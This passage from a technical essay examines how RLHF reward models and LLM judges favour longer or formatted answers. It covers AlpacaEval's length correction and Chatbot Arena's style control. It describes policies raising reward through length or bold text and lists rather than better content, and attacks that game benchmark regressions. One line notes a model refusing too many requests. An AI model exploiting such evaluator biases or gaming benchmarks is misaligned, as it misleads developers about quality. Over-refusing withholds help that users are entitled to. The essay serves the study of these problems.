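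The RLCD results give less support to this reading. Most of the modified runs lost to standard PPO there, but so did the run with β tripled. Its answers were slightly longer than standard PPO's, so shorter answers cannot explain its loss.

The clearest evidence that RLHF can work without longer answers came from balanced data on Stack. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the base policy's, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. Random pairing did equally well on Stack with answers of 256 tokens, about as long as standard PPO's. Better preference data therefore improved the answers whether they became shorter or stayed long. The researchers suggest that Stack contains other features that a reward model can learn easily once length no longer predicts the preferred answer.

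A common objection to the length-only experiment is that the judges may favour long answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 favours verbosity as a judge. Such a preference could have inflated the win rates of both standard and length-only PPO. But it cannot have decided every comparison, because the longest of eight answers did poorly and 148-token answers beat 257-token ones. It is still unclear how much the preference contributed to the 56% to 64% win rates, and only human judges could settle that.

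### Why the reward models favoured length

The preference data are the obvious possible cause of the longer responses. In all three datasets the longer answer is preferred more often, but not by much. Always picking the longer answer is correct for 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models reached 62%, 70% and 80% accuracy, respectively, so they had learned something besides length.

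The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, correlated length with reward model score within each set, and averaged the correlations. The averages were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT's reward model depended most on length, although its data had the weakest imbalance. On RLCD, the correlation remained strong even after balancing.

To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models learned. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and averaged the score difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair over the last four. For most pairs the average was close to zero, which means the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. A minority had large differences in either direction. When the preferred answer scored much higher, it was nearly always the longer one, and when the rejected answer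 scored much higher, it was usually the longer one too.

One plausible explanation is that the preference in most pairs depends on qualities a 7-billion-parameter reward model cannot reliably recognise, such as whether a technical answer is correct. These pairs change the weights in inconsistent directions, so their effects largely cancel out. Length is easy to recognise and predicts the preferred answer slightly more often than not, so its small effects add up. WebGPT fits this explanation, since its reward model was the least accurate and the most dependent on length.

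On RLCD, removing the easy pairs left the reward model less able to learn anything with confidence, much as on WebGPT, and made the length pattern worse. Increasing the reward model to 13 billion parameters raised its accuracy only slightly. DPO also lengthened answers on all three tasks, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

Another experiment shows that the preference for length depends on what the annotators were asked to judge. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because refusals are both short and safe, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. The outputs eventually began to look strange, so this reward model had other weaknesses. By contrast, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and found a strong positive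 relation between length and score across 4,000 answers.

### Prediction against measurement

The within-prompt correlations can be used to check the covariance calculation in the previous section. Under weak, ideal optimisation, a feature's share of the gain is the square of its correlation with the score. Singhal and colleagues did not calculate this share, but it can be calculated from their published figures alone.

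| Task | Within-prompt correlation | Predicted length share | Length share from buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 52% | 98% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 30% | 47% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 45% | 73% |

The prediction puts the tasks in the right order, but the measured shares are 1.5 to 1.9 times the predicted ones. Some of this difference may arise because a squared correlation captures only a straight-line relation, while length buckets can follow any curve. If scores rose steeply up to 100 tokens and then levelled off, the squared correlation would understate how well length predicts the score.

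The prediction also assumes weak optimisation, so it should be more accurate when β is larger. With β tripled, length accounts for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD in the bucket analysis. The WebGPT and Stack figures move slightly closer to the prediction, but the RLCD figure moves further away, so strong optimisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch.

The bucket method also has problems. On WebGPT, the two policies' mean lengths are 130 tokens apart, so the long buckets hold few of the base policy's answers, and those few are unusual. If a bucket has no answers from the base policy, there is no difference to average, and counting the difference as zero attributes the whole gain in that bucket to length.

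Buckets also mix answers to different prompts, which can badly distort the shares. Suppose the base policy answers one prompt briefly and wrongly, scoring 0, and another at length, scoring 1. Training makes the first answer correct and, incidentally, long, which raises its score to 0.5, and leaves the second unchanged. The mean score rises by 0.25, all of it from correctness. But in the long bucket, the base policy averages 1 and the trained policy 0.75, so the non-length gain is negative and the share attributed to length is 175%. If prompts with long answers tended to have low scores instead, the error would be in the opposite direction. Comparing answers to the same prompt would avoid the problem but leave even fewer pairs of equal length.

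Both columns of the table overstate the effect of length, because the regression and the buckets both attribute to length the reward for features that vary with it, such as the number of examples. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of length. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to change only its length, then rewrite the result back to the original length. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out side effects such as corrected typos, which occur both times. For several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller by this method than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

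The rewriting study used newer reward models than the PPO experiments did, so its finding may not apply to them. It is also a narrower test, because an instruction to lengthen an answer and change nothing else produces mostly padding, whereas a policy in training can lengthen its answers by adding content. A reward model could give little reward for padding and still favor the longer answers that PPO produces.

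The remaining explanation is that training changes length sooner than it changes features that must be adjusted differently for different prompts. *Cliff* (2026) points out that a model's answer length depends on its probability of stopping at each position. If this probability were constant, lowering it from 1% to 0.43% would raise the mean length from 100 to 230 tokens. The KL divergence would be 0.47, less than the usual formula gives for best-of-4. Actual lengths vary less than this calculation assumes, so the true KL divergence is higher.

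*Cliff* also derives the pressure on length in GRPO. Each token receives its answer's advantage, which is the answer's reward relative to the group, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. The total pressure towards longer answers is therefore proportional to the covariance between advantage and length in the group. When the reward is for correctness, GRPO lengthens answers only if the correct ones are already longer. If the reward came from a learned model, GRPO would amplify any correlation between score and length, whether or not the longer answers are better.

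If length is only the first feature to change, other features should catch up with more training. But Singhal and colleagues tried runs of up to 400 steps and generally found no further improvement in reward or in the judges' preferences. Either the other features changed very slowly, or the policy couldn't gain much from them.

PPO can also change length for reasons unrelated to the reward model's preferences. It averages its loss over the tokens of an answer, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this can favour longer answers when the final reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The base policy's mean score was −0.45 on WebGPT, so the effect may have contributed there. On RLCD the mean score was 4.4, so the effect would have shortened the answers, but they grew by 59%.

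### Newer models

The three experiments used small models from 2023, short answers and reward models that were often wrong. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* nevertheless cites them as showing that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF, though it notes that all the evidence comes from chat. Recent results suggest that how much of the gain length explains depends a good deal on the reward model.

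As with WebGPT, some newer training runs produced longer answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers from PPO without a KL penalty approached the maximum length the model could generate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers by Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

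In the closest recent counterpart to the original experiments, a large improvement remained after correcting for length. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran PPO on Qwen3-4B-Base with 5,000 chat prompts and Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model. They used no KL penalty and allowed up to 3,072 tokens, so the policy had plenty of room to write longer answers. Policies trained with the reward model on more open-ended prompts did write longer answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat prompts. But the length-controlled win rate of the policy trained on chat prompts rose from 4.3% to 61.2%.

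Training on math problems with a reward for correct answers alone gave only 29.9% on the same measure. On Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark, the policy trained with the reward model still led by 77.0 to 62.8 after a correction for length and formatting. The size of these gains depends heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, but the policies ranked in the same order.

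The experiment also started from a model without supervised fine-tuning, so part of the improvement may come from learning to behave like an assistant, which Singhal and colleagues' starting models could already do. Yin and colleagues measured judged quality, not the reward gain at equal length, so their results don't show what share of the reward gain came from length and can't be compared with the 98%, 47% and 73% figures.

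Differences between reward models may explain why the newer results vary. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Yin and colleagues used, on school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model scored a short correct answer above a wrong one, and how often it did so when the correct answer was padded to more than twice the length. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance with short correct answers, but usually chose correctly when the correct answer was long. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

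Other measurements show a weaker preference for length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Length and score correlated at 0.31, and the longest answer won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% if length made no difference. Squaring the correlation would give a length share of about 10%, although the correlation is pooled across prompts and may differ within prompts.

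A policy can learn length bias even from a reward model that has little of it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares training methods that used the same reward model, which had been trained to counteract length bias. Methods that used its scores directly showed little tendency to gain reward through length. DPO and the related method SimPO, which used the scores only to decide which of two answers was better, still showed that tendency. Reducing the scores to a choice between two answers discards how much better one is, and the comparison suggests that length bias can return at that step.

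For models that reason before they answer, total response length is a poor guide to what the reward model scores highly. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA model, responses quickly became longer, but most of the growth was in the reasoning. The judge that set the reward received only the final answer, so the longer reasoning could not have affected its scores directly. Repeating the bucket experiment on such a model would require measuring the length of the final answer separately from that of the reasoning.

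## Comparing answers at equal length

Three years before Singhal and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI researchers found a case in which most of the improvement from RLHF remained after correcting for length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating the posters' own summaries and then with PPO. Labellers preferred the largest PPO-trained model's summaries to the posters' about 70% of the time.

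The trained policies also wrote longer summaries. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each human choice from which policies had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With the log ratio set to zero, which represents equal length, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was still predicted to win about 65% of comparisons with the authors' summaries. Length explained about a third of its improvement over the supervised model of the same size.

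This figure is a share of a gain in human preference, so it isn't comparable with length's 98% share of the reward gain on WebGPT. The task also left little room for padding. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and defined the goal as the best summary under 48 tokens. When labellers rated the summaries on separate scales, the RLHF policies did better on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and improved most on coverage. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so correcting for length probably removed some of the quality the labellers had been told to look for.

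The size of the correction can also depend on which policy's summaries are adjusted for length. The researchers tried the same policies on news articles, with labellers scoring summaries from 1 to 7. The RLHF policy averaged 5.25 with 175 characters, and the supervised model averaged 4.41 with 127. They estimated that 100 more characters would add 0.87 points for the RLHF policy but only 0.38 for the supervised model. Lengthening the supervised summaries to 175 characters would therefore close 22% of the gap, while cutting the RLHF summaries to 127 would close 50%. The percentages differ because the RLHF policy gained more from extra length, and neither is a better estimate of the share of the gap due to length.

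*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up on book summaries, corrected for length in its instructions to labellers. It asked them to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and to choose the one that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality. This method avoids the regression, but it relies on labellers being able to allow for length mentally.

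### The regression in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average over prompts is the raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues correct it with a regression much like the one for Reddit summaries, plus a term for the prompt. With the baseline fixed, the probability that the model wins on prompt x is

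σ(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γ_x).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the effect of length on the judge's choice. The tanh function flattens out, so a large difference in length counts for only a little more than a moderate one. The last term adjusts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline, where γ_x is that difficulty and ψ is its effect on this model's chances.

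A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates γ_x for each prompt. A separate regression for each model then estimates θ, φ and ψ, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. The researchers drop the length term and average σ(θ + ψ·γ_x) over the prompts to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose there are only two prompts, with γ = 1 and γ = −1, and that ψ = 0.5. The base policy has θ = −1.5, and length has no effect on its results. Its log-odds of winning are −1 and −2, or probabilities of 27% and 12%, so its win rate is 19% with or without the correction. After RLHF, θ = −0.5 and φ = 1. The new policy's answer is 800 characters longer than the baseline's on one prompt and the same length on the other, so s = 400.

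On the first prompt, the length term is now tanh(2), or 0.96. The log-odds on the two prompts are 0.96 and −1, so the win probabilities are 72% and 27%, and the raw win rate is their average, 50%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0 and −1, the win probabilities are 50% and 27%, and the length-controlled win rate is 38%. RLHF has raised the raw win rate by 30 points and the length-controlled win rate by 19, so 63% of the gain remains after controlling for length.

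The correction adjusts every model to GPT-4 Turbo's average length of 2,049 characters, rather than to the length of the model's own base policy. Models that write shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo usually score higher after the correction. Claude 3 Opus, which averages 1,388 characters, rises from 29.0% to 40.4%. For a terse base policy, the length-controlled score is therefore a prediction about answers much longer than those it normally writes.

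The estimate of φ also depends on length varying from prompt to prompt. If a policy pads every answer by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't distinguish its effect from θ. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on φ, for reasons explained below. This penalty would tend to shift the benefit of uniform padding into θ, where the correction doesn't remove it.

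### Tests of the correction

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The open model Mixtral hardly changed after the correction, with 23.0% and 23.2%. Claude 2.1 still rose from 18.2% to 30.3%, so either the regression didn't remove all of the length effect or the request for detail improved the answers in other ways.

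They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive rather than conclusive (bootstrap p = 0.07). LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported a correlation of only 0.91 for the corrected score among 20 top models, which are harder to tell apart, in a comparison that favoured LMSYS's own benchmark, Arena-Hard.

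Removing the effect of length improves agreement with people, which is a little surprising because people like long answers too. AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, reports that crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time when the lengths differed noticeably. Most of the GPT-4 judges listed there had similar rates. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of annotators in 62.2% of cases, nearly as often as a single annotator did (65.7%).

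Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to exploit the leaderboard. The models that lost the most places after the correction were open models trained with RLHF, while proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, moved up. A preference for length may do little harm when answers vary in length for ordinary reasons, but much more harm once developers select models by a score that rewards length. A high correlation across dozens of models doesn't show that the correction accurately measures how much one model improved.

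### Scores before and after preference tuning

The table compares win rates on AlpacaEval before and after preference tuning. The scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct and both Mistral scores come from a 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) gives the scores of the tuned Llama models. The last row is from *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), which used an older and weaker baseline model, so only the changes in that row can be compared with those in the other rows. KTO is another variant of DPO.

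| Model and method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 22.6 → 39.5 (+16.9) | 22.9 → 41.8 (+18.9) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO | 22.6 → 37.7 (+15.1) | 22.9 → 44.0 (+21.1) |
| Mistral 7B, KTO | 14.7 → 33.2 (+18.5) | 17.1 → 29.7 (+12.6) |
| Small instruction-tuned model, DPO | 32.9 → 34.4 (+1.5) | 16.4 → 15.0 (−1.4) |

The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,521 characters, well above the baseline's length, and about two thirds of its gain remains after the correction. The Llama gains grow after the correction. The SimPO policy's answers averaged 1,763 characters, shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, so the regression predicts that it would have won more often at equal length. In the last row, the raw score rises and the corrected score falls, but both changes are about as large as the sampling error with 805 prompts.

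The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. Sun reports that on Google's Gemma 2 9B, DPO beat a variant called AlphaDPO on the raw score (70.4% to 65.3%) but lost on the corrected one (66.9% to 74.9%). The DPO answers were 13% longer.

Another way to control for length is to change the baseline's answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers in different length ranges, the shortest under 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000. They then compared each model answer with a reference in the same range. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO, which had lengthened its answers by about 80 words.

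| TÜLU 2 size | Gain against ordinary references | Gain against matched references |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.60 → 8.33 (+4.73) | 5.84 → 9.04 (+3.20) |
| 13 billion | 4.35 → 10.82 (+6.47) | 8.07 → 13.17 (+5.10) |
| 70 billion | 7.34 → 15.67 (+8.33) | 10.94 → 17.90 (+6.96) |

In percentage points, 68%, 79% and 84% of the gain remains. But a point is harder to gain at a win rate of 4% than at 8%, and these models start from different places on the two scales. In log-odds, the scale of a reward model's scores, 53%, 56% and 67% of the gain remains. Much of the gain remains either way, though the smallest model loses almost half of it in log-odds.

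### The information in a longer answer

Hu and colleagues object to correcting for length after the fact, because length mostly affects a judge through the content of the extra words. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They assume a judge's view of quality rises with the sum of the two.

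Their experiments changed one part while trying to hold the other steady. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times triples its length without adding information, and these answers lost to the originals more often than they won, as did answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details. When asked for detail, GPT-4 gave answers with more information, which won 65.8% of comparisons with its ordinary answers, while its concise answers won 16.0%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the judge's preferences, though entropy doesn't distinguish useful facts from superfluous ones.

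They then asked people to judge answers GPT-4 gave under three prompts. The third, "Quality Enhancement", was an instruction to give detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that these answers won, according to people and according to the length-controlled score.

| Prompt | People, original lengths | People, matched lengths | Length-controlled score |
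|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

Hu and colleagues compare the last column with the first and conclude that the length-controlled score matches human preference poorly. The two differ by 16 points on average, and the raw win rate is much closer to human preference. But the length-controlled score estimates what the judge would choose if the two answers were equally long, and the first column reports people's judgments of answers of unequal length. The second column is a fairer test, and it differs from the length-controlled score by less than 6 points on average.

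The last row conflicts with the regression, which predicts that the Quality Enhancement prompt brings no benefit at equal length. People still preferred those answers 58.9% of the time. The regression may have removed real quality because better answers also tended to be longer. GPT-4 may also write worse when it has to hit a word count, which would make the matched references easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting an answer to a given length may change its quality.

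The main reply to the objection is that the length-controlled win rate was never a measure of quality. Dubois and colleagues say they estimate what the win rate would be if the answers had equal length, and they list as a limitation the assumption that one wants this comparison. It suits a summary with a word limit, but for a legal memo it runs into the mediator problem. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, makes a similar concession about its own statistical controls. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer becomes both longer and better, and observational data can't separate the two effects.

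The regression removes only the advantage it attributes to length, not a fixed amount per character, so a policy's score should not fall if its extra text did nothing for its win rate. Some researchers nevertheless treat the correction as a penalty on long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that DPO on preferences labelled by GPT-4o led to a low AlpacaEval score, and suggests that the length correction was the cause because the answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model.

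### What remains in a length-controlled score

Dropping the length term leaves θ, which captures everything else that makes the judge prefer one model. If training teaches a policy to open every answer with a confident summary without making answers longer, and the judge prefers such answers, the length-controlled win rate rises by the habit's full effect. An increase of 0.5 in θ takes an evenly matched model from a 50% win rate to 62%, whether it comes from fewer factual errors or from one stylistic habit. The correction removes part of a habit's effect only if the habit varies with length from prompt to prompt.

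A gain that remains after controlling for length may therefore still come mostly from one feature. Fein and colleagues point out that a score for the whole system also does not show whether a reward model still favours the longest of several answers to one prompt.

The regression can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost and the full ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw score was 3.7% and the corrected score was 25.9%, which fell to 12.2% when they penalised large values of φ. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported a more extreme attack, which gave the same answer to every prompt and obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

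Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include a term for any other known bias, such as a preference for lists. Each new term removes the effect of one more named feature from θ and leaves the rest.

### Length control in 2026

By October 2026 the public AlpacaEval leaderboard was almost two years out of date. According to Klu, it was last updated in December 2024 and lists none of the frontier models released since. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods. Sun treats the length-controlled win rate as the main result, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) also reports it. *Olmo 3* (2025) kept the length correction but replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, so its scores can't be compared with those on the old leaderboard.

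Papers correct Arena-Hard scores less consistently. Yin and colleagues reported scores corrected for length and formatting, while *AdaDPO* (2026) treats the benchmark as having no length-controlled score and warns that its Arena-Hard results can't fully separate length from quality. Leaderboards based on human votes have moved towards correcting for several features together. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without a style correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

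*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, checks for length bias without correcting the scores. Across 800 reports, it found almost no correlation between word count and judged quality, and little association within most tasks. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the judge ignores length. If longer reports contained more mistakes, the penalty for those mistakes could cancel out a bias toward length and leave the correlation close to zero.

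## Lists, bold text and other formatting

A length-controlled score can still rise because of formatting, which a policy can add to almost any answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly judges and reward models prefer formatted answers, how easily a reward model learns that preference, and how the preference then affects a policy. They studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

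### Answers that differ only in formatting

The easiest way to look for such a preference is to count patterns in preference data. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 18.5% of the preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of the rejected ones. But the preferred answers were also 20% longer, and the better models may have used more exclamation marks. The counts can't show whether voters responded to the exclamation marks, the length or the content.

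Zhang and colleagues therefore made pairs of answers that were identical except for one pattern. They had seven open chat models answer Arena prompts, chose 200 answers that contained the pattern, and removed it from a copy of each. A judge with no preference would choose the original about half the time, counting a tie as half a win. A consistent preference must come from the pattern or its removal. The table shows how often five of the judges and reward models they tested preferred the original.

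| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

With 200 pairs, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so most of these preferences are far larger than chance would produce. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, almost always preferred bold text but showed no clear preference for or against lists. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases. The retraining weakened the preference for bold text but strengthened the preference for lists.

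GPT-4 Turbo's figure for lists is less certain than the others. The paper's detailed results give 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which works out to 71%, counting each tie as half a win, instead of 75.75%. On either figure, GPT-4 Turbo often had no preference, but when it had one it nearly always chose the list.

Removing bold text isolates the effect of formatting better than removing lists, because deleting the asterisks leaves the sentence intact. A list without its markers can become a string of fragments, and a judge's lower score may reflect those fragments more than the loss of the list. The models that wrote the original answers also presumably used this formatting where it suited the question, so adding lists to answers that lack them might have a smaller effect on scores, or a negative one.

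A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for bold text would score the bold version higher in all 200 pairs, but a policy would gain almost no reward by using bold. The effect was larger in the forecasting study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, where removing all formatting lowered the score by about half a standard deviation.

### How little biased data is enough

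To see how a reward model learns the preference, Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They kept pairs with a clear difference in score and deleted any that contained the pattern under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the pattern.

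| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. For lists, those first 100 pairs produced most of the effect.

A small number of added pairs is enough because the rest of the data doesn't counteract them. A pair in which neither answer has a list gives the reward model no reason to score lists higher or lower. In the added pairs, the list is the only difference, so scoring lists higher is the only way to reduce the loss. Ordinary data would also contain thousands of pairs in which the answer with a list sometimes lost, and these would weaken the effect of a hundred added pairs.

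The experiment with added pairs shows how easily the bias can arise, but reward models can also acquire it from ordinary data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without deleting the formatted answers or adding any pairs, it preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. When they deleted every bold answer, the reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, about two standard errors above one half. This remaining preference may come from the chat model on which the reward model was built.

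### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first used these reward models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that already tended to use both patterns. They sampled five answers to each prompt and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. All four reward models made bold text and lists more common, including the baseline model, which had shown no preference for lists in the matched pairs. This is consistent with the covariance identity, because answers with lists may score higher for other reasons, such as being longer or better organised.

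The reward model trained on added pairs for both bold text and lists preferred bold text in 83% of matched pairs. But when best-of-n used this model, the share of answers with bold text rose only from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

For a rough estimate of bold text's share of the reward gain, suppose the 51.9% came from best-of-4, which raises a normally distributed score by 1.03 standard deviations. The share of bold answers rose by 0.18 of its own standard deviation, so the correlation between bold text and the score would be about 0.18. Squaring this gives a share of about 3%. If half of the variation in bold text were between prompts, where best-of-n can't select for it, the share would be about 6%. A larger n would make both figures smaller. A reward model can thus prefer bold text almost uniformly while most of the gain comes from elsewhere.

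Stronger optimisation had a larger effect. For these runs, the researchers trained a supervised model that rarely used bold text, using the reward model with both biases. They compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts, three rounds of DPO on 20,000 prompts each, and PPO. The last two rows of the table show runs by other groups that started from the same model but used reward models trained on more data, without the added pairs.

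| Policy | Bold | Lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Earlier DPO run, several rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Earlier PPO run | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

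The single round changed lists much more than bold text. This is expected from the covariance identity, because about a quarter of the starting model's answers had lists and only one in 270 had bold text. Once the first round had made bold text more common, later rounds had many more examples of it to reinforce.

Repeated rounds also relax the KL penalty, because each one measures drift from the latest policy instead of the original. Over the three rounds, the odds of an answer containing bold text rose about 99-fold, or 4.6 in natural log odds. With β at 0.1, three ideal rounds have a combined tilt strength of 30, so a reward difference of about 0.15 points (4.6/30) for bold text would be enough to produce the whole increase.

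The length-controlled win rate tripled over the same three rounds, while GSM8K rose by less than four points and scores on harder maths and on coding moved by less than one point. This doesn't show that formatting raised the win rate, because most chat prompts test neither maths nor coding, and the policy may have improved in other ways. The policy from the earlier DPO run used more bold text than any of Zhang and colleagues' policies, so a policy can come to format heavily without biased pairs.

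### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's rankings come from human votes, so they can show whether people share the judges' preference. Its operator, first LMSYS, then LMArena and now Arena, began correcting for formatting in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + Σ_j c_j·z_j).

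Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z_j compares the two answers on one feature, which is either length or the number of headers, lists or bold elements. It is the difference between the two values divided by their sum, then normalised so that the coefficients c_j can be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, and 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. The length correction in AlpacaEval works similarly but has no terms for formatting.

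| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four terms included, one unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, and one unit of lists by only 1.03. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large. Most of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists. Adding the formatting terms barely changes the length coefficient, so formatting explains little of the preference for length.

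Small coefficients can still matter for a model whose style differs greatly from its opponents'. Controlling for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone put GPT-4o-mini 11th, and controlling for length alone put it 8th. These two results overlap because the formatting terms absorb part of the length effect when length is left out.

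GPT-4o-mini's high rank had already puzzled observers, who expected a small model to do worse. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks. Claude also refused too many requests. Voters can reasonably hold that against it, and none of the four style terms measures it directly.

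### Llama 4 Maverick

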